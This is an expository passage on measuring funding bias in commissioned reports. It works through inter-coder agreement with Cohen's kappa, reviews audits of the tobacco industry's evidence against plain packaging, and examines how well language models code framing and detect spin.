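One test is whether the report makes a forecast that someone can check. In two reports for a retailers' alliance, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that plain tobacco packs in Australia would add 15 to 45 seconds to each sale, with small shops suffering most. According to Evans-Reeves and colleagues, three tobacco companies had created and funded the alliance, and evidence from Australia has since refuted the claim that sales would take longer. A warning that a law "could harm innovation" can't be refuted this way, because it gives neither an amount nor a date.

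A report's forecasts can be checked against events, so this test depends little on the critic's opinion. But one failed forecast may be bad luck, and an author can predict the right result for the wrong reasons, as the two former Solicitors General partly did on net neutrality.

### Coding many reports

Nobody can establish a consistent lean from one report. Researchers need many reports and a codebook, which is a set of written rules for classifying them. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of news coverage, uses political scientist Robert Entman's definition of framing, which gives coders four things to look for: how an author defines the problem, explains its cause, judges it morally and proposes to solve it. For a paper on robot liability, coders could record whether the author treats injuries or lawsuits as the main problem, whom the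 author holds responsible, and whether the author recommends more or less liability.

Vague classification rules produce unreliable results. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) separately classified the same political texts. In one task, their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the texts again, their agreement rose to 0.64, though part of the gain may have come from reading the texts a second time. For commissioned reports, guidance on mixed cases matters most, because an author may support federal preemption only under certain conditions.

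Coding rules can favour a sponsor. When Epstein and Clarke counted funded law articles, they had to decide whether a salary from a research institute counted as funding, and whether to trace the institute's donors. They admit that a funder who wanted to expose industry might have led them to search donor records, and that an industry funder might have led them to choose narrower rules. Publishing the codebook before anyone reads the reports limits the temptation to choose rules that suit a funder.

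Someone other than the coders should then remove sponsors' names, logos and acknowledgements, much as Huss and colleagues did for mobile-phone studies. Coders may still recognise a defence firm's style, so asking them to guess each sponsor would show whether the blinding worked.

Two coders should work separately, for example by each marking whether each of 40 reports favours limits on liability. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of their agreement.

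| | Second coder: favours limits | Second coder: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: favours limits | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| First coder: does not | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 18 + 16 = 34 reports, or 85%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each coder marked 52.5% of the reports as favouring limits and 47.5% as not. If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have marked the same report as favouring limits 0.525 × 0.525 = 27.56% of the time, and as not favouring them 0.475 × 0.475 = 22.56% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, about 50.1%.

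Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (85 − 50.1) ÷ (100 − 50.1), or about 0.70. Kunjar and colleagues follow a common convention in which a kappa above 0.6 is substantial and one of 0.8 or more is near perfect.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. If both had marked 33 reports as favouring limits and only one as not, and had disagreed on the other six, three in each direction, they would still have agreed on 85%. But chance agreement would have been 82%, and kappa only about 0.17. This could easily happen with reports from a single trade association. In one such task, coders for Nakamura and colleagues agreed 90% of the time but scored only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two coders. Researchers should therefore publish both percentage agreement and kappa, and include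 enough reports that favour limits and enough that don't.

The six disputed reports also make the final count uncertain. If none of them favours limits, 18 of the 40 reports do (45%), and if all of them do, the total is 24 (60%). Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting such a range when texts remain ambiguous, since a single figure would hide the uncertainty. The range is correct only if the coders were right about the other 34 reports.

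A high kappa means other people could probably apply the rules and get similar results. The rules could still be wrong, because two defence lawyers might agree perfectly that a cap on damages is a neutral reform. Pairing a former defence lawyer with a former plaintiffs' lawyer would expose some of these shared assumptions.

Finally, the test needs a comparison set of reports on the same question by authors the sponsor didn't pay. Researchers can then calculate an odds ratio, as Barnes and Bero did for the reviews of passive smoking.

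### Audits of the tobacco submissions

Hatchard, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *A critical evaluation of the volume, relevance and quality of evidence*, applied a simple codebook to the 77 pieces of written research that the four companies' submissions cited to argue that standardised packaging would not work. They recorded each piece's subject, any ties to the tobacco industry, and whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and compared the set with the 37 studies in the government's systematic review. A second researcher coded a random fifth of the data without seeing the first researcher's codes, and they agreed on 97%. A third coded all of it, with 94.7% agreement. These figures are high, but the codes mostly recorded facts rather than judgements.

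| Evidence | Items | No known industry tie | In a peer-reviewed journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' evidence on standardised packaging | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Companies' evidence on tobacco packaging in general | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Companies' evidence on other subjects | 51 | 47 | 30 |
| Government review's evidence on standardised packaging | 37 | 37 | 21 |

The 51 items on other subjects show how neutral, respectable sources can hide selective use of evidence. Many were independent studies of why young people smoke, and each could be sound, but none of the 51 dealt with packaging. A reader who checked only the quality of the journals might have concluded from so much good research on other causes that packs don't matter.

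Hatchard and colleagues conclude that the companies' evidence on standardised packaging was of lower quality than the review's. Their conclusion is partly true by definition, because they treated independence from the industry as a mark of quality. Peer review is separate evidence, since none of the companies' 17 sources had been peer reviewed, compared with 21 of the review's 37. The comparison is also uneven, because the government's reviewers had gathered studies systematically, while the companies were arguing a case.

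Evans-Reeves and colleagues did a similar count for the companies' claims about smuggling and economic harm. Of the 74 items they could obtain, 35 had industry ties, and the companies had not disclosed the tie in 32 of those. JTI had written two of the other three itself. None of the 35 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and 23 contained only opinion. The definition of a tie was broad, though, and included accepting hospitality from a tobacco company or belonging to its supply chain.

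Ulucanlar and colleagues checked whether two of the companies, BAT and JTI, had represented their sources accurately. They compared each reference in the pages about whether the policy would work with the original source. They found 28 misleading uses of evidence in 15 pages from BAT and 13 in 26 pages from JTI. BAT cited a survey in which none of the main reasons for giving up smoking involved packaging, but packaging had not been among the answers people could choose. BAT also used a line from a technical appendix to argue that graphic warnings made no detectable difference to smoking. The American regulators who wrote the appendix had concluded that the warnings would reduce smoking, but had too little data to be sure by how much.

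Anyone can confirm these examples, but the totals are harder to interpret. Ulucanlar and colleagues did not report how many references were accurate, so readers cannot calculate an error rate, and they did not check health campaigners' submissions in the same way. One researcher did most of the coding. Two others coded 13% of the material and settled differences by discussion. The team did not report a measure of agreement.

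The Bath researchers also had a position. Anna Gilmore, who worked on all three studies, was an unpaid council member of Action on Smoking and Health, which campaigns against smoking, and a cancer charity helped to fund the work. Hatchard and colleagues disclosed this and deposited their data in a public archive, where a sceptic can recode it.

### When the hired critic has a point

The companies' experts examined 23 of the 37 studies in the government's review and judged all 23 unreliable, although the review team had rated 21 of them medium quality and two high. A critic who rejects every study on one side gives readers little help in telling good studies from bad. But some of the complaints were accurate. No country had yet introduced plain packs, so there was no evidence from everyday life. Devinney criticised the balance of one experiment's design, and Ulucanlar and colleagues accept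 that it was not completely balanced, although they think he exaggerated the consequences.

JTI also complained that the government's review was not a meta-analysis, which combines the numbers from many studies into one estimate. The reviewers had thought the studies too different to combine. *Just how plain are plain tobacco packs* later combined them in a meta-analysis, so JTI had at least identified an analysis that researchers could do. The same article notes that two independent academic groups had examined the review and found it of a high standard.

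Those groups were advising Sir Cyril Chantler, whom the British government had asked to re-examine the evidence. For the *Chantler Review*, he met tobacco companies and tobacco-control experts, considered evidence from both sides, and visited Australia in March 2014. A government that can't check 1,521 pages itself can appoint a similar reviewer.

### Language models as coders

Checking four pages a day is too slow for thousands of reports, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do some of the work. Kunjar and colleagues developed a codebook of seven frames from American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.57 in their first round and 0.84 after discussing their disagreements. Against the first author's final labels, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.63 and two open-weight models scored between 0.46 and 0.52. Kunjar and colleagues conclude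 that the human coders did better, but the models had no similar discussion.

Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students and 13 models apply identical instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students did not discuss the texts. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. Models also tended to disagree about the same texts that divided the students. Together, the two studies suggest that models code about as well as careful people working alone, and that people who talk through their disagreements do better.

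Framing is probably easier for a model to classify in short, simple texts. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) tested a model on 500 Reddit posts about countries such as North Korea. The model matched the human consensus on 85% of posts (kappa 0.79), while the human coders had matched each other on 81.8% (kappa 0.75). Most of the model's errors came in posts that contained several frames, and a fifty-page white paper contains many more.

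A language model that can detect spin can still be influenced by it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 summaries in which researchers favourably described their own cancer trials, although the trials had failed on their main measure. An earlier team had rewritten each summary neutrally, changing, for example, "at least as effective as" to "not more effective than". When asked whether a summary contained spin, 22 models averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%.

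Yun and colleagues found that spin in summaries of a treatment swayed every model more than human experts, whose ratings of the treatment's benefit rose by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The spin also remained when models rewrote the summaries in plain language. Suitable prompts could reduce the effect. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the risk is relevant to anyone who has a model summarise a commissioned report.

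Models also have biases. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all three models tested on political stances softened strong judgements towards neutral. A model that did this to commissioned reports would mark some one-sided papers as balanced and make a funding effect look smaller than it is. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of French headlines, warns that a model trained on slanted news may reproduce the slant it is supposed to detect. Similarly, a model trained on many defence firms' articles could treat their framing as normal.

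Some of the evidence on this is encouraging. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis with models of different political orientations and got the same main findings. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. That would save much of the labour, but it would miss any report that all the models misread in the same way. Two people with opposed leanings would also need to code a random sample of the reports on which the models agree, to catch those errors.
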